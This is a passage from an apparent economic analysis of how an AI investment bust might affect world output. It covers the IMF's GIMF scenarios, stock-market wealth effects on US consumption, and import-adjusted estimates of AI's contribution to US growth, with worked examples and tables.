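The economists therefore assumed, rather than derived from GIMF, that a loss of confidence would spread to lenders around the world. If spreads rose only in the United States, other countries would lose output mainly through trade. GIMF may also omit a direct way for a US crash to hurt foreigners, which is through losses on the trillions of dollars of US shares they own. In the older description of the model, the only foreign assets a region holds are bonds.

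### Does lower investment explain the whole loss?

The published results for investment and output can be checked against each other. For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel out, so output consists of investment plus consumption by households and governments. If *w* is investment's share of output, then

change in output = *w* × change in investment + (1 − *w*) × change in consumption.

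For the combined layer of bond yields and financial conditions, where investment falls by 3 percent and makes up about a quarter of world output, the IMF economists' figures give

−0.6 = 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × change in consumption.

Consumption would have to rise by 0.2 percent. That would be odd in a layer that makes borrowing more expensive, because the Bank of Finland found that higher interest rates reduce consumption in GIMF.

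Rounding might explain part of the gap. If the unrounded falls were 2.6 percent for investment and 0.64 percent for output, consumption would hardly change. The 3 percent might also refer only to investment by companies, since GIMF treats public investment, such as roads, as government spending. Investment by companies is a smaller share of output than total investment. If that share is a fifth, a 3 percent fall lowers output by 0.6 percent without any change in consumption. This seems more likely than a rise in consumption, but the economists did not define investment in the box.

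Under either explanation, lower investment accounts for roughly all of the lost output in the first year. If investment falls in the same proportion to output in the financial-conditions layer, that layer's 0.4 percent loss of output would come with a fall in investment of about 2 percent.

### Interest rates and budgets soften the loss

When companies invest less, demand weakens and inflation slows, so central banks following the rule cut interest rates. That makes loans cheaper and offsets some of the increase in spreads. Bernanke and Gertler argued that when a central bank lowers market interest rates, the premium on risky loans also tends to fall. One reason is that lower rates raise the value of companies' assets, and therefore their net worth.

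Suppose spreads rise by 50 basis points and forecast inflation falls by 0.2 points, as it does worldwide in the combined layer. Under the example rule above, the central bank cuts its rate by 30 basis points, so a company's borrowing rate rises by only 20. Because inflation is lower, the company will repay its loan in money worth slightly more than it would otherwise have been, so its borrowing cost after inflation rises by 40 basis points. If the central bank doesn't cut, that cost rises by 70.

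When people earn less, they pay less tax and some receive unemployment benefits, so government budgets offset part of their lost income. If a worker loses $100 of wages, pays $20 less tax and receives $30 in benefits, their income falls by only $50. In GIMF this has a large effect on households that can't borrow, because they spend every extra dollar. These changes, called automatic stabilisers because they need no new government decision, also increase public debt. In the Finnish simulation, the ratio of government debt to GDP rises by nearly 2 percent in the short term, and a fiscal rule later stops it from growing forever.

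Scenario A includes automatic stabilisers and central banks that respond to the shocks. The IMF economists did not publish a version without them, so readers can't tell how much larger the loss would have been.

### What if inflation is too high for rate cuts?

The full scenario is much less favourable to rate cuts than the financial-conditions layer alone. In 2026, tariffs add 40 basis points to US inflation and lead the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise its policy rate by 20 basis points. Higher inflation expectations add another 30 basis points to both inflation and the policy rate. These two layers alone raise the rate by half a percentage point relative to the baseline.

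Financial stress still makes the rate increase smaller in the model, because the policy rule gives a lower rate if tighter credit lowers forecast inflation. For example, if tariffs alone would raise the rate by 50 basis points and a fall in share prices alone would lower it by 30, the central bank raises it by 20. Real central banks might be less willing to offset one against the other. After several years of high inflation, officials might prefer to wait until it has clearly slowed, and companies would face higher borrowing costs in the meantime.

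The danger was greatest in the United States, where an AI downturn would probably begin. In January, the IMF forecast that US core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, would not return to 2 percent until 2027. US households still expected high inflation over the following year. Inflation in the euro area was already close to target, so the European Central Bank had more freedom to respond.

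The IMF's January advice reflected this difference. If demand weakens in a country where inflation is at or near target, the central bank might lower interest rates gradually, as long as inflation stays under control. Where inflation is still too high, the central bank should be more careful and wait for the data. The IMF wanted governments to let automatic stabilisers work. Any extra help should have a fixed end date and go only to the households and companies that suffer most. Governments should pay for it with savings or new revenue elsewhere, especially if they have little room to borrow.

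If the boom continued instead, the IMF expected the surge in technology investment to raise the neutral interest rate, most of all in the United States. This means a higher *r̄* in the rule above, which gives a central bank less reason to cut rates. Faster growth might also improve some governments' finances, and the IMF wanted them to use the extra money to reduce their debts. In other countries, higher interest rates might make debt harder to afford, and the IMF wanted governments there to reduce their deficits without delay.

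If the boom ended, the neutral rate would probably fall again. A policy rate that had been about right would then be too high, and the central bank would have to cut it just to avoid making the downturn worse. Following the IMF's advice to be careful while inflation is above target could then deepen the downturn.

### What the model leaves out

The IMF has changed GIMF many times, and the October box only briefly describes the version used for Scenario A. That version may still have several simplifications found in the older documents.

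GIMF divides production broadly into goods and services that countries trade and those they don't. In the published descriptions, it has no separate AI industry, and so no chip maker whose sales depend on a few data-centre companies. Only Scenario B, the favourable one, treats investment in AI equipment and software as a separate shock.

Companies can go bankrupt in GIMF, but in the standard version this does little damage to banks, because lenders spread their money over many borrowers and charge enough to cover the expected failures. A real crash might cause much larger losses than lenders planned for, and banks that lose money may stop lending even to healthy companies. Governments in the model can't default, because the fiscal rule eventually stabilises their debts.

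Claessens and Kose (2017), in a survey of research on finance and the economy, distinguish two channels, one that works through borrowers' finances and one that works through lenders' finances. The standard version of GIMF includes the first and mostly omits the second. *Banks in The Global Integrated Monetary and Fiscal Model* (Andrle, Kumhof and colleagues, 2015) describes a version that IMF economists built with both. It adds banks that can lose money on loans and must meet international capital requirements. The October economists did not mention using this version.

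The published descriptions of GIMF also contain no fire sales. In a fire sale, investors who need cash quickly sell assets at low prices, which reduces the wealth of other owners of similar assets. Some of them then have to sell too, and prices fall further. *Macroeconomics with Financial Frictions*, a survey by Brunnermeier, Eisenbach and Sannikov (2012), explains that such spirals can make the damage grow much faster than the original shock. The descriptions don't include links between particular companies either, so if one large AI company stopped paying its suppliers, GIMF could not trace the losses from one supplier to the next.

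The modellers simplified partly because the calculations were too hard. In 2009, Benes and colleagues first put into GIMF a full, nonlinear version of the financial accelerator, which makes heavily indebted economies react more strongly to bad news. They found it very difficult to solve for shocks as large as they wanted to study. One solution was to replace the equations with straight-line approximations around a normal year, which kept bankruptcies and their costs but lost the stronger reaction of indebted economies. The IMF also needs a single model for many questions, and adds detail where needed. For example, Carton, Fernandez-Corugedo and Hunt (2017) added corporate taxes in *No Business Taxation Without Model Representation*. For October 2025, the economists changed how strongly tariffs and exchange rates affect inflation, which suited a scenario mainly about trade.

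The company with $100 million of debt and $100 million of net worth shows when a straight-line approximation is inaccurate. The table gives the rise in its debt-to-net-worth ratio, in percentage points.

| Fall in the value of its assets | True rise | Straight-line approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.2 | 4 |
| 10% | 25 | 20 |
| 25% | 100 | 50 |

The approximation is good for a small fall but captures only half the increase after a large one. In a review of models of finance and the economy, Dou, Fang, Lo and Uhlig (2019) similarly found that straight-line methods leave out important effects and give biased estimates of how an economy responds to a shock. The error may be small for the modest decline in Scenario A. But a stock market crash five times as large could reduce world output by considerably more than 2 percent, which is five times the Scenario A loss.

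It isn't certain that the economists used a linear version for Scenario A. The Bank of Finland described the premium in its own version as nonlinear, with much larger increases after a big loss of net worth, and the IMF did not specify its method in October. The choice affects whether the January figure would also apply to an AI correction alone, because the economists added the financial tightening to a world economy that tariffs and inflation had already weakened. In a linear model, the tightening would lower output by the same 0.4 percent in a healthy economy. In a nonlinear model, the loss from a mild AI correction alone might be somewhat smaller, because companies that had not already lost profits to tariffs could cope better with tighter credit.

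## How much would a fall in share prices cut household spending?

When share prices fall, shareholders feel poorer and spend less, which economists call the wealth effect. The IMF's January warning relied heavily on this effect, but the simulation behind its 0.4-point estimate seems to include little of it. A separate calculation suggests that a 20 percent fall in US share prices would lower US household spending by about 1.1 percent of US output a year. That is about 0.16 percent of world output using the IMF's usual weights, less than half of the IMF's estimate. Economists disagree about how strongly households react, and their estimates imply a loss of 0.05 to 0.27 percent of world output.

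### The US market is bigger than in 2001 but probably less overpriced

US shares were worth 132 percent of a year's output in 2001 and 226 percent in January 2026, according to the IMF blog post by Gourinchas and Adrian. A 10 percent fall in prices would therefore have wiped out wealth equal to 13 percent of output in 2001, compared with 23 percent in 2026. A fall of 17.5 percent in 2026 would wipe out as much wealth, relative to output, as a 30 percent fall in 2001.

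Measuring from 2001 exaggerates the increase somewhat, because share prices had been falling since March 2000. The Economist's *Rich and retail investors keep pouring cash into stocks* finds that stock market wealth has risen by 50 percent relative to output since the dot-com bubble burst in 2000. The IMF's figures imply a rise of 71 percent since 2001.

A stock market can grow faster than the economy without being overpriced, as long as companies' profits grow too. Gourinchas and Adrian found that share prices had risen less relative to profits than in the late 1990s, which fits their estimate that US shares were only about half as overvalued as they were then. That makes a very large fall less likely, but a smaller fall in a bigger market can destroy just as much wealth. As an illustration, if shares were 40 percent too expensive in the dot-com boom and 20 percent too expensive in 2026,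 prices would have to fall by 29 percent and 17 percent respectively to return to a fair level. In both cases, shareholders would lose wealth equal to about 38 percent of a year's output.

By late 2026, shares looked more expensive. In September, *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (Mitra and Rapach, 2026) found that the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio, which compares share prices with average profits over the previous ten years, was approaching levels last seen at the peak of the dot-com boom. The ratio makes shares look expensive when profits have grown quickly, as they have at the large technology companies, because the average includes much lower profits from years ago.

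The market had also grown relative to the economy. In November, Baker calculated in *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026) that a 30 percent fall would wipe out about $24 trillion, which implies a market worth $80 trillion, or roughly 250 percent of US output. On 17 November, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was already about 5 percent below its recent high (Marketplace, *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending*, 2026). A further fall of about 8 percent would bring the market back to about 230 percent of output, close to its January level.

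### How much less do people spend when they lose a dollar?

The wealth effect is hard to measure because share prices and spending often fall together for other reasons. If investors expect a recession, they sell shares and prices fall. When the recession arrives, people lose their jobs and spend less, and the fall in share prices appears to have caused the drop in spending.

In *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy*, Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek (2021) compared US counties whose residents owned different amounts of stock. When the market rises, counties with more stock gain more wealth, although all of them belong to the same national economy. The economists estimated each county's share ownership from dividends reported on tax returns and added an estimate for retirement accounts. They then checked whether employment and pay rose faster after a market rise in counties whose residents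 owned more shares.

When a county's stock wealth rose by an amount equal to 1 percent of its labour income, total pay was about 0.022 percent higher seven quarters later, and employment was about 0.008 percent higher. The extra jobs were in home building and in businesses that serve local customers. Industries that sell mostly to other parts of the country did not hire more. This is good evidence that local spending was the cause, because a general boom would have helped those industries too. Counties whose residents held more stock had also not been growing unusually fast before the market rose.

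Chodorow-Reich and colleagues converted these results into spending using a model of the local economy, with standard values for labour's share of income and for how much one person's spending raises other people's incomes. They found that an extra dollar of stock wealth raises a household's annual spending by about 3.2 cents two years later. They also estimated that a 20 percent rise in share prices would increase hours worked nationwide by at least 0.7 percent if central banks did not react. A 20 percent fall should have roughly the opposite effect if people respond to losses as they do to gains.

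Earlier estimates vary widely. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues mention two studies of US states that found almost no effect, and a survey of households that suggested 5 to 15 cents per dollar of share wealth. A later study by one of the same survey researchers added data up to 2008 and found a weaker effect. A Swedish study followed individuals' portfolios and found about 3 cents for the richest 30 percent, who own most of the shares. This agrees with the county study, which is reassuring because the two used different countries and methods.

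Newer US estimates range from about 1 cent to 5 cents:

- Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a note by economists at the Federal Reserve, compared national consumption with income and wealth over several decades. They found an effect of just over 1 cent for shares and 5 cents for housing.
- Fortune (2025) reported an estimate of 5 cents from the consultancy Oxford Economics, up from less than 2 cents in 2010. By September 2026, the firm's estimate was 4 cents, according to Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026).
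- Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, a study from the French central bank, fitted a model to US data from 1990 to 2019 and applied it to 2025. They concluded that rising wealth caused about half of that year's 2.1 percent growth in consumption. The result depends on an effect of about 2.7 cents, according to Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026).
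- The economist Jason Furman argued in November 2026 that the effect has been only 1 cent since the pandemic, as Baker reports.

The Oxford estimate is unclear because Fortune also describes it as a 0.05 percent rise in spending for every 1 percent rise in stock wealth, and treats the two versions as equivalent. American households owned about $51 trillion of shares and funds in mid-2025, according to Econbrowser's *What If?*, which is roughly two and a half times their annual spending. The second version would therefore mean only about 2 cents of extra spending for each extra dollar of stock wealth.

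Furman argues that Americans have gained a huge amount of stock wealth in five years, yet consumption is not an especially large share of output. Baker suspects that people spent some of their gains on homes, which the national accounts count as investment rather than consumption. If Baker is right, a fall in share prices would hurt the housing market more than the consumption figures suggest.

The 2022 stock market slump is consistent with a small or medium effect. Americans' shareholdings fell by a quarter relative to output that year, according to The Economist, but consumption kept growing, though more slowly towards the end of the year. The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026) shows that the value of US shares and similar stakes owned by Americans fell by about $11 trillion between June 2021 and June 2022. At 3 cents per dollar lost, they would have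 spent about $340 billion less a year, or roughly 2 percent of consumption. That would slow consumption growth noticeably but wouldn't necessarily stop it, especially since many households still had savings from the pandemic.

Three cents is a reasonable central assumption, mainly because the county study best separates cause from coincidence. But its data predate the pandemic, so Furman could be right that the effect has since weakened.

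### Does it matter that rich people own most of the shares?

The top fifth of US households own about 87 percent of company shares, according to a figure from RBC Economics that Gregory (2026), in *Stock Gains Now Drive Twice as Much Spending*, cites. This could make the wealth effect smaller, because rich people can lose a lot of money without having to change how they live. Beach and colleagues estimated that the fifth of households with the highest incomes spend only 0.8 cents more for each extra dollar of wealth, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. Weighting these numbers by share ownership gives

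0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 7.5 = 1.7 cents.

Beach and colleagues also found that the effect for all kinds of wealth, including housing, fell from 3.3 cents before 2012 to 2.7 cents afterwards. They attributed nearly all of the decline to the growing share of wealth owned by high-income households.

Mitra and Rapach found instead that consumption has become more sensitive to the stock market. Both findings could be right, because the total effect depends on how many dollars people lose as well as how much they cut spending for each dollar lost. At 3.3 cents per dollar, a 10 percent fall in the market in 2001 would have lowered spending by 0.44 percent of output. At 2.7 cents, the same fall in January 2026 would lower it by 0.61 percent, because the market has grown so much relative to output.

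Concentrated share ownership might also make the economy more fragile, because rich households do a large share of the spending. The top fifth account for 36 percent of all spending, according to an estimate that the accounting firm RSM uses. If they cut their spending by 3 percent, total consumption would fall by 1.1 percent. Chakrabarti (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that the growing gap in retail spending between richer and poorer Americans resembles the gap in their financial wealth, and asked whether a market correction would hurt shops.

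Rich people probably first cut spending on things they can easily do without. Oxford Economics found that this kind of spending responds more to changes in wealth than spending on essentials does. If shareholders eat out less often, waiters lose income, and are likely to cut their own spending by much more than 3 cents for each dollar they lose. The county study's employment figures include these local knock-on effects, but its estimate of 3.2 cents does not.

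There may be a similar effect on investment. In a model described on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, an unexpected rise in interest rates seems to reduce output by 20 percent less when 55 percent of households own shares than when 25 percent do. Share prices move less when more households own shares, so companies change their investment plans less. But this result is about interest rates, and an AI crash might work differently.

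Concentrated share ownership probably reduces how much each dollar of losses directly cuts spending. It is less clear whether it reduces the total damage, because that depends on how many other people lose income when the rich spend less.

### A worked example

Suppose US shares fall by 20 percent and stay there. A fall of that size wouldn't be extreme, since the S&P 500 has fallen by more than 25 percent five times since the middle of the 20th century (Mitra and Rapach). In November 2026, the consultancy Capital Economics expected the index to be 17 percent below its October peak at the end of 2027 (Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

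The example uses the IMF's market value of 226 percent of output and an effect of 3 cents. Foreigners own 18.3 percent of US shares, according to the U.S. Treasury, and their losses don't directly affect American households. The fall in US household spending, as a share of US output, is therefore

0.20 × 226 × (1 − 0.183) × 0.03 = 1.1 percent.

The market loses about $14.4 trillion, or 45 percent of a year's US output. Americans bear about $11.7 trillion of this loss and spend about $350 billion less a year. If companies cut production by the same amount, world output falls by 0.16 percent at purchasing power parity, where the United States accounts for 14.5 percent of the total, or by 0.28 percent at market exchange rates. The 0.16 percent figure is the right one to compare with the IMF's January estimate if the IMF used its usual weights, which are based on purchasing power parity.

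The table shows how the result changes with the size of the fall and the strength of the wealth effect.

| Fall in US share prices | Loss of US output, at 3 cents | Loss of world output, at 1 cent | At 3 cents | At 5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% | 0.03% | 0.08% | 0.13% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 0.05% | 0.16% | 0.27% |
| 35% | 1.9% | 0.09% | 0.28% | 0.47% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 0.13% | 0.40% | 0.67% |

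If American shareholders cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, US share prices would have to halve before this drop in spending alone reduced world output by 0.4 percent. The "modest decline" in Scenario A was surely much smaller. If it was 10 percent, the drop in spending would account for only about a fifth of the IMF's January estimate. In the IMF's April 2026 scenario, where US shares fall by 20 percent, lower spending by American shareholders would account for about a quarter of the loss from lower share prices and tighter credit. Most of the loss in both scenarios must therefore come from other effects, such as higher borrowing costs.

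For the United States, the effect is more serious but probably not enough to cause a recession. Consumption makes up nearly 70 percent of US output, so a loss of 1.1 percent of output is about 1.6 percent of consumption. According to Econbrowser, consumption grew by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If the whole effect arrived within a year, consumption growth would slow to about 0.9 percent. Baker is more pessimistic and says that a 30 percent fall in share prices, combined with the end of the AI investment boom, would "almost certainly" cause a recession.

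Other estimates of the spending loss are similar:

| Source | Fall in share prices | Estimated loss | The same fall in the example above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz Trade | 20% | 1 to 1.5% of US output | 1.1% of output |
| Econbrowser | 26% | 1.9% of US consumption, at 3 cents | 2.1% of consumption |
| Baker | 30% | Just over 2% of US output | 1.7% of output |

Baker's estimate is higher partly because it uses a later and larger market value and includes shares that foreigners own.

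The example leaves out several things that could change the result. People take time to adjust their spending, and the 3.2 cents in the county study is the effect after two years. If only half of it arrived in the first year, world output would fall by 0.08 percent that year instead of 0.16. Share prices might also recover before most people had changed their habits. If the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, households and companies would borrow and spend more, which would offset some of the loss. But workers who lost income would also spend less.

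The share that foreigners own is also uncertain, but it matters far less than the size of the wealth effect. The Treasury's 18.3 percent is a share of $109 trillion of US equities, a total that includes investment funds, partnerships and other stakes not traded on an exchange. The IMF's figure for the market's value is only about $72 trillion. If all foreign-owned equities were part of that smaller market, the foreign share would be about 28 percent, and the loss in the example would fall from 1.1 to 1.0 percent of US output.

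### How foreign shareholders spread the losses

Foreigners owned $19.9 trillion of US equities in June 2025, up from $3 trillion in 2008, according to the U.S. Treasury. Their share of all US equities rose from 11 percent to 18.3 percent. In the year to June 2025, most of the increase in their holdings came from rising prices and the rest mainly from new purchases. These are the latest full figures, and the Treasury expects to publish preliminary ones for June 2026 by the end of February 2027.

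| Region | US equities owned, June 2025 | Share of foreign holdings | Loss if their value falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $9.6 trillion | 48% | $1.9 trillion |
| of which the euro area | $4.9 trillion | 25% | $1.0 trillion |
| Americas outside the United States | $4.9 trillion | 25% | $1.0 trillion |
| of which Caribbean financial centres | $2.6 trillion | 13% | $0.5 trillion |
| Asia | $4.5 trillion | 23% | $0.9 trillion |
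| Australia and Oceania | $0.8 trillion | 4% | $0.2 trillion |
| Africa | $0.04 trillion | 0.2% | $0.01 trillion |
| Total | $19.9 trillion | 100% | $4.0 trillion |

The estimated total loss of $4.0 trillion is probably too high, because some of these holdings are in money market funds and other investments that wouldn't fall as much as shares. The regional figures also don't show exactly who would lose money. The Cayman Islands appear to own $2.2 trillion of US equities, more than Canada, the United Kingdom or Japan, but most of this belongs to investment funds whose customers live elsewhere, and some of those customers are American. Ireland and Luxembourg also host funds with foreign customers, so part of Europe's loss would fall on people outside Europe.

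Exchange rates could make foreign investors' losses larger or smaller. If US shares fell by 20 percent and the dollar fell by 5 percent against the euro, a European investor would lose 24 percent in euros. If the dollar rose instead, the investor would lose less than 20 percent.

If foreign owners reacted as strongly as Americans are assumed to in the example, they would spend about $120 billion less a year, or about 0.1 percent of world output at market exchange rates. The real effect is likely to be smaller, because governments and central banks own about 11 percent of the foreign-held equities and don't cut consumer spending as households do when share prices fall. Households in Europe also depend less on the stock market. Shares make up nearly 40 percent of household wealth in the United States but only 15 percent in France, where more of them are stakes in unlisted businesses, as Bigot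 and Espic point out. If foreigners cut spending by 1 cent per dollar of lost wealth, they would spend only $40 billion less a year, or 0.03 percent of world output.

That estimate covers only US shares, and other stock markets would probably fall too. In its April scenario, the IMF assumed a 15 percent fall outside the United States, so foreign households would also lose money on their own countries' shares. Investors in emerging economies own only about 9 percent of foreign-held US equities, so their direct losses from a US crash would be fairly small.

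## How much growth would be lost if spending on AI equipment fell?

An AI downturn would make shareholders poorer and reduce what companies spend on chips, servers and data centres. If US companies cut this spending by 30 percent, US output would fall by roughly 0.3 percent and world output by 0.15 to 0.17 percent, not counting any effects on share prices or credit. The US loss would be modest because the country imports most of the equipment. Suppliers in Taiwan, Korea and other Asian economies would bear more than half of the total loss.

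### Why imported chips don't count towards US output

GDP measures production, but statisticians usually calculate it by adding up spending:

GDP = *C* + *I* + *G* + *X* − *M*.

*C* is household consumption, *I* is investment, *G* is government spending on goods and services, *X* is exports and *M* is imports. Statisticians subtract imports because the other items include goods produced abroad.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on a US data centre: $25 million on the building and power supply and $75 million on computing equipment, of which $60 million is imported. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so US GDP rises by $40 million. If the company cancels the project, US output is $40 million lower and foreign suppliers lose $60 million of sales. These proportions are consistent with a Tom's Hardware report that computing components make up as much as three quarters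 of the cost of an AI data centre, and that companies spend most of that money overseas.

The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so economists estimate AI investment from broader categories. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) combined software, data centres, power facilities and computers. They multiplied each category's share of GDP by its annualised growth after inflation, with a small correction for compounding. If computers make up 1 percent of GDP and investment in them grows at an annual rate of 40 percent, they contribute about 0.4 points to growth.

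They then subtracted net imports of computers and parts, but counted only a fraction of these imports because some are laptops for households. That fraction is capital goods' share of all imported capital and consumer goods. The total is still approximate. It includes ordinary office software and power lines for factories unrelated to AI, but leaves out networking equipment and doesn't subtract chips that companies import separately. Epoch AI, a research group, tries to remove ordinary office computers by projecting the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending forward and attributing only spending above that trend to AI.

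### Estimates range from zero to 1.3 points

In January 2026, the IMF estimated that a pickup in technology spending added about 0.3 points to annualised US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. According to *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026), an analyst at the consultancy Pantheon Macroeconomics found that US companies' investment in equipment would have declined without AI spending.

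Some economists think AI added less than 0.3 points. TechRadar's *'Basically zero'* reports that Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, called AI's contribution in 2025 "basically zero" because imports cancelled out the boost. The analyst Joseph Politano estimated that AI contributed 0.2 points of the year's 2.2 percent growth. Jason Furman calculated that technology investment accounted for 92 percent of US growth in the first half of 2025, but his figure doesn't subtract imports.

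In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, applies three methods to the same data and gets different results. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, all information-processing equipment, software and data centres accounted for 50 percent of US growth. Without unrelated items such as photocopiers and medical instruments, the share was 44 percent. After subtracting net imports of computers and chips, it was 36 percent. Knightley concludes that AI is responsible for about a third of US growth, or nearly 0.8 points if the economy grows by 2.3 percent in 2026, as the IMF expects.

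| Estimate | Period | Contribution to US growth | Imports subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatzius | 2025 | About 0 | Yes |
| Politano | 2025 | 0.2 points | Yes |
| IMF | First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3 points | Not stated |
| Soto and colleagues | Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.14 points (0.75 before imports) | Yes |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 points (1.18 before imports) | Yes |
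| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | 36% of growth (44% before imports) | Yes |

The Federal Reserve economists' quarterly figures, reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), fluctuate because imports do. Imports offset about 55 percent of the investment over the two quarters combined. In November 2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo estimated that AI investment had added 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). His estimate is closer to the Federal Reserve economists' totals before imports are subtracted than to their totals after.

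An investment boom can add little to GDP growth, as happened in the US in the third quarter of 2026. According to the first official estimate, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent (Wiseman, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The government later raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, mainly because investment and consumer spending were stronger than first estimated (BEA, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). But Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

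Analysts at the Russian firm Euler put the drag from imports at about 1.5 points, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). They think companies were buying early to avoid a tariff that would begin in December. Some of that equipment may have gone into storage, where it counts as inventories and not yet as investment in computers. An estimate that subtracts the imports but ignores the inventories understates AI's contribution in the quarter when the equipment arrives and overstates it when companies install it.

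A contribution to growth of 0.2 to 0.8 points therefore seems reasonable for 2026. The low end covers mostly data centres and their equipment, while the high end also includes software.

### A worked example

The five largest US technology companies may spend up to $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 2.2 percent of US output. *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限？* (冯, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs estimates $725 billion to $765 billion for the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Both figures are only a rough guide to AI investment in the United States, because the companies build some data centres abroad and their budgets can include other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Their budgets also leave out the cost of building the data centres they lease, which other firms pay.

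The example uses $700 billion and assumes that 60 percent goes on imports. This is slightly more than the 55 percent above, because the Federal Reserve economists' total includes software, most of which Americans write themselves. If companies cut their spending by 30 percent, the direct loss as a share of US output is

2.2 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.26 percent.

Companies spend $210 billion less. US producers lose $84 billion of that and foreign suppliers lose $126 billion.

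| Cut in AI investment | Fall in spending | Loss of US output | Loss to foreign suppliers | Loss of world output at market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $70 billion | 0.09% | $42 billion | 0.06% |
| 30% | $210 billion | 0.26% | $126 billion | 0.17% |
| 50% | $350 billion | 0.44% | $210 billion | 0.28% |
| 100% | $700 billion | 0.88% | $420 billion | 0.57% |

The import share affects how the loss is divided between the US and other countries, but not the world total. The 30 percent cut would lower US output by 0.40 percent if imports made up only 40 percent of the spending, and by 0.13 percent if they made up 80 percent.

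The IMF normally measures world output at purchasing power parity, which counts output in Taiwan and Korea at roughly twice its dollar value. On that measure, the 30 percent cut lowers world output by about 0.15 percent. AI investment would have to fall by 70 to 80 percent to lower world output by 0.4 percent if share prices and credit did not add to the loss.

The 30 percent cut is about as large as the one in the IMF's April 2026 scenario, where a 3 percent fall in US investment, or roughly $190 billion, lowers world output by 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Simple accounting therefore explains most of that loss, and the rest probably comes from people and companies who lose income and spend less.

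The size of these knock-on effects depends on the *multiplier*, the total change in output for each dollar of lost spending. Econbrowser suggests that it may be small for most AI equipment, with data centres and power stations as possible exceptions. The builders and electricians who work on them live locally and spend much of their income there. Cancelling an order for Taiwanese servers has little effect on these workers unless the company also cancels the building.

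Other companies might also invest more if AI companies spent less, which would offset some of the loss. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is crowding out other investment. Businesses in some areas can't find construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. If AI companies stopped hiring these workers, some postponed projects could go ahead. But projects that stopped because interest rates are high or customers are scarce wouldn't restart just because workers were available. Restarting the others would take months, so other investment would probably do little to reduce the loss in the first year.

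Subtracting imports may also make the United States look safer than it is. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, is an American company that has its chips made in Taiwan. When a US company cancels an order for an imported server, part of the lost revenue would have gone to Nvidia and its shareholders.

### Spending can stop growing without falling

AI investment adds to growth only if it rises from the year before. If companies spent a record $700 billion one year and the same amount the next, the second year's spending would add nothing to growth.

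According to 冯, the World Trade Organization (WTO) expects global spending on AI infrastructure to rise by at least 30 percent in 2026, and market analysts it cites expect a further rise of 10 to 20 percent in 2027. The table applies these rates to the $700 billion, using 15 percent for 2027 and assuming constant prices and the same 60 percent import share.

| Path | AI investment | Direct contribution to US growth that year | US output compared with the expected path |
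|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: up 30% | $700 billion | +0.20 points | – |
| 2027: up 15%, as expected | $805 billion | +0.13 points | 0 |
| 2027: no change | $700 billion | 0 | −0.13% |
| 2027: down 30% | $490 billion | −0.26 points | −0.40% |

Economic growth slows even if everything goes as expected, because spending rises by 15 percent instead of 30 percent. The last column is comparable with the IMF's scenarios. A 30 percent fall in spending from the previous year's level does more harm if forecasters had expected an increase than if they had expected no change, because the expected increase is lost too.

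Rising prices complicate this because growth depends on the quantity of equipment bought, not the amount spent. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Baker. At that rate, a company that increases its computer budget by 13 percent in a year can buy only about as many computers as it did the year before. AI investment could therefore stop contributing to growth while companies' reported spending keeps rising.

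### Asian suppliers would lose more than the United States

In January, the IMF described Asia's strong exports of semiconductors and other equipment as the counterpart to the investment boom. Technology exports were growing fast enough to offset weakness in Asia's other exports. Asia has since become more dependent on the boom.

World trade in the goods needed for AI, such as chips, servers and chip-making machines, grew by 16 percent in 2024, 31 percent in 2025 and 67 percent in the first half of 2026, according to WTO figures that 冯 reports. These goods made up less than 15 percent of goods trade but 47 percent of its growth. East and Southeast Asia supplied more than half of the increase in AI exports in the second quarter, and North America was the main source of demand. *全球经济复苏悄然“踩刹车”，AI撑起半壁贸易增量* (潘, 2026) reports a similar finding from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade agency, that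 AI hardware contributed 6.8 points to growth in goods trade in the first half of the year, compared with 0.2 points a decade earlier. Total goods trade grew by about 15 percent in value, so it would have grown roughly half as fast if AI trade had stayed flat.

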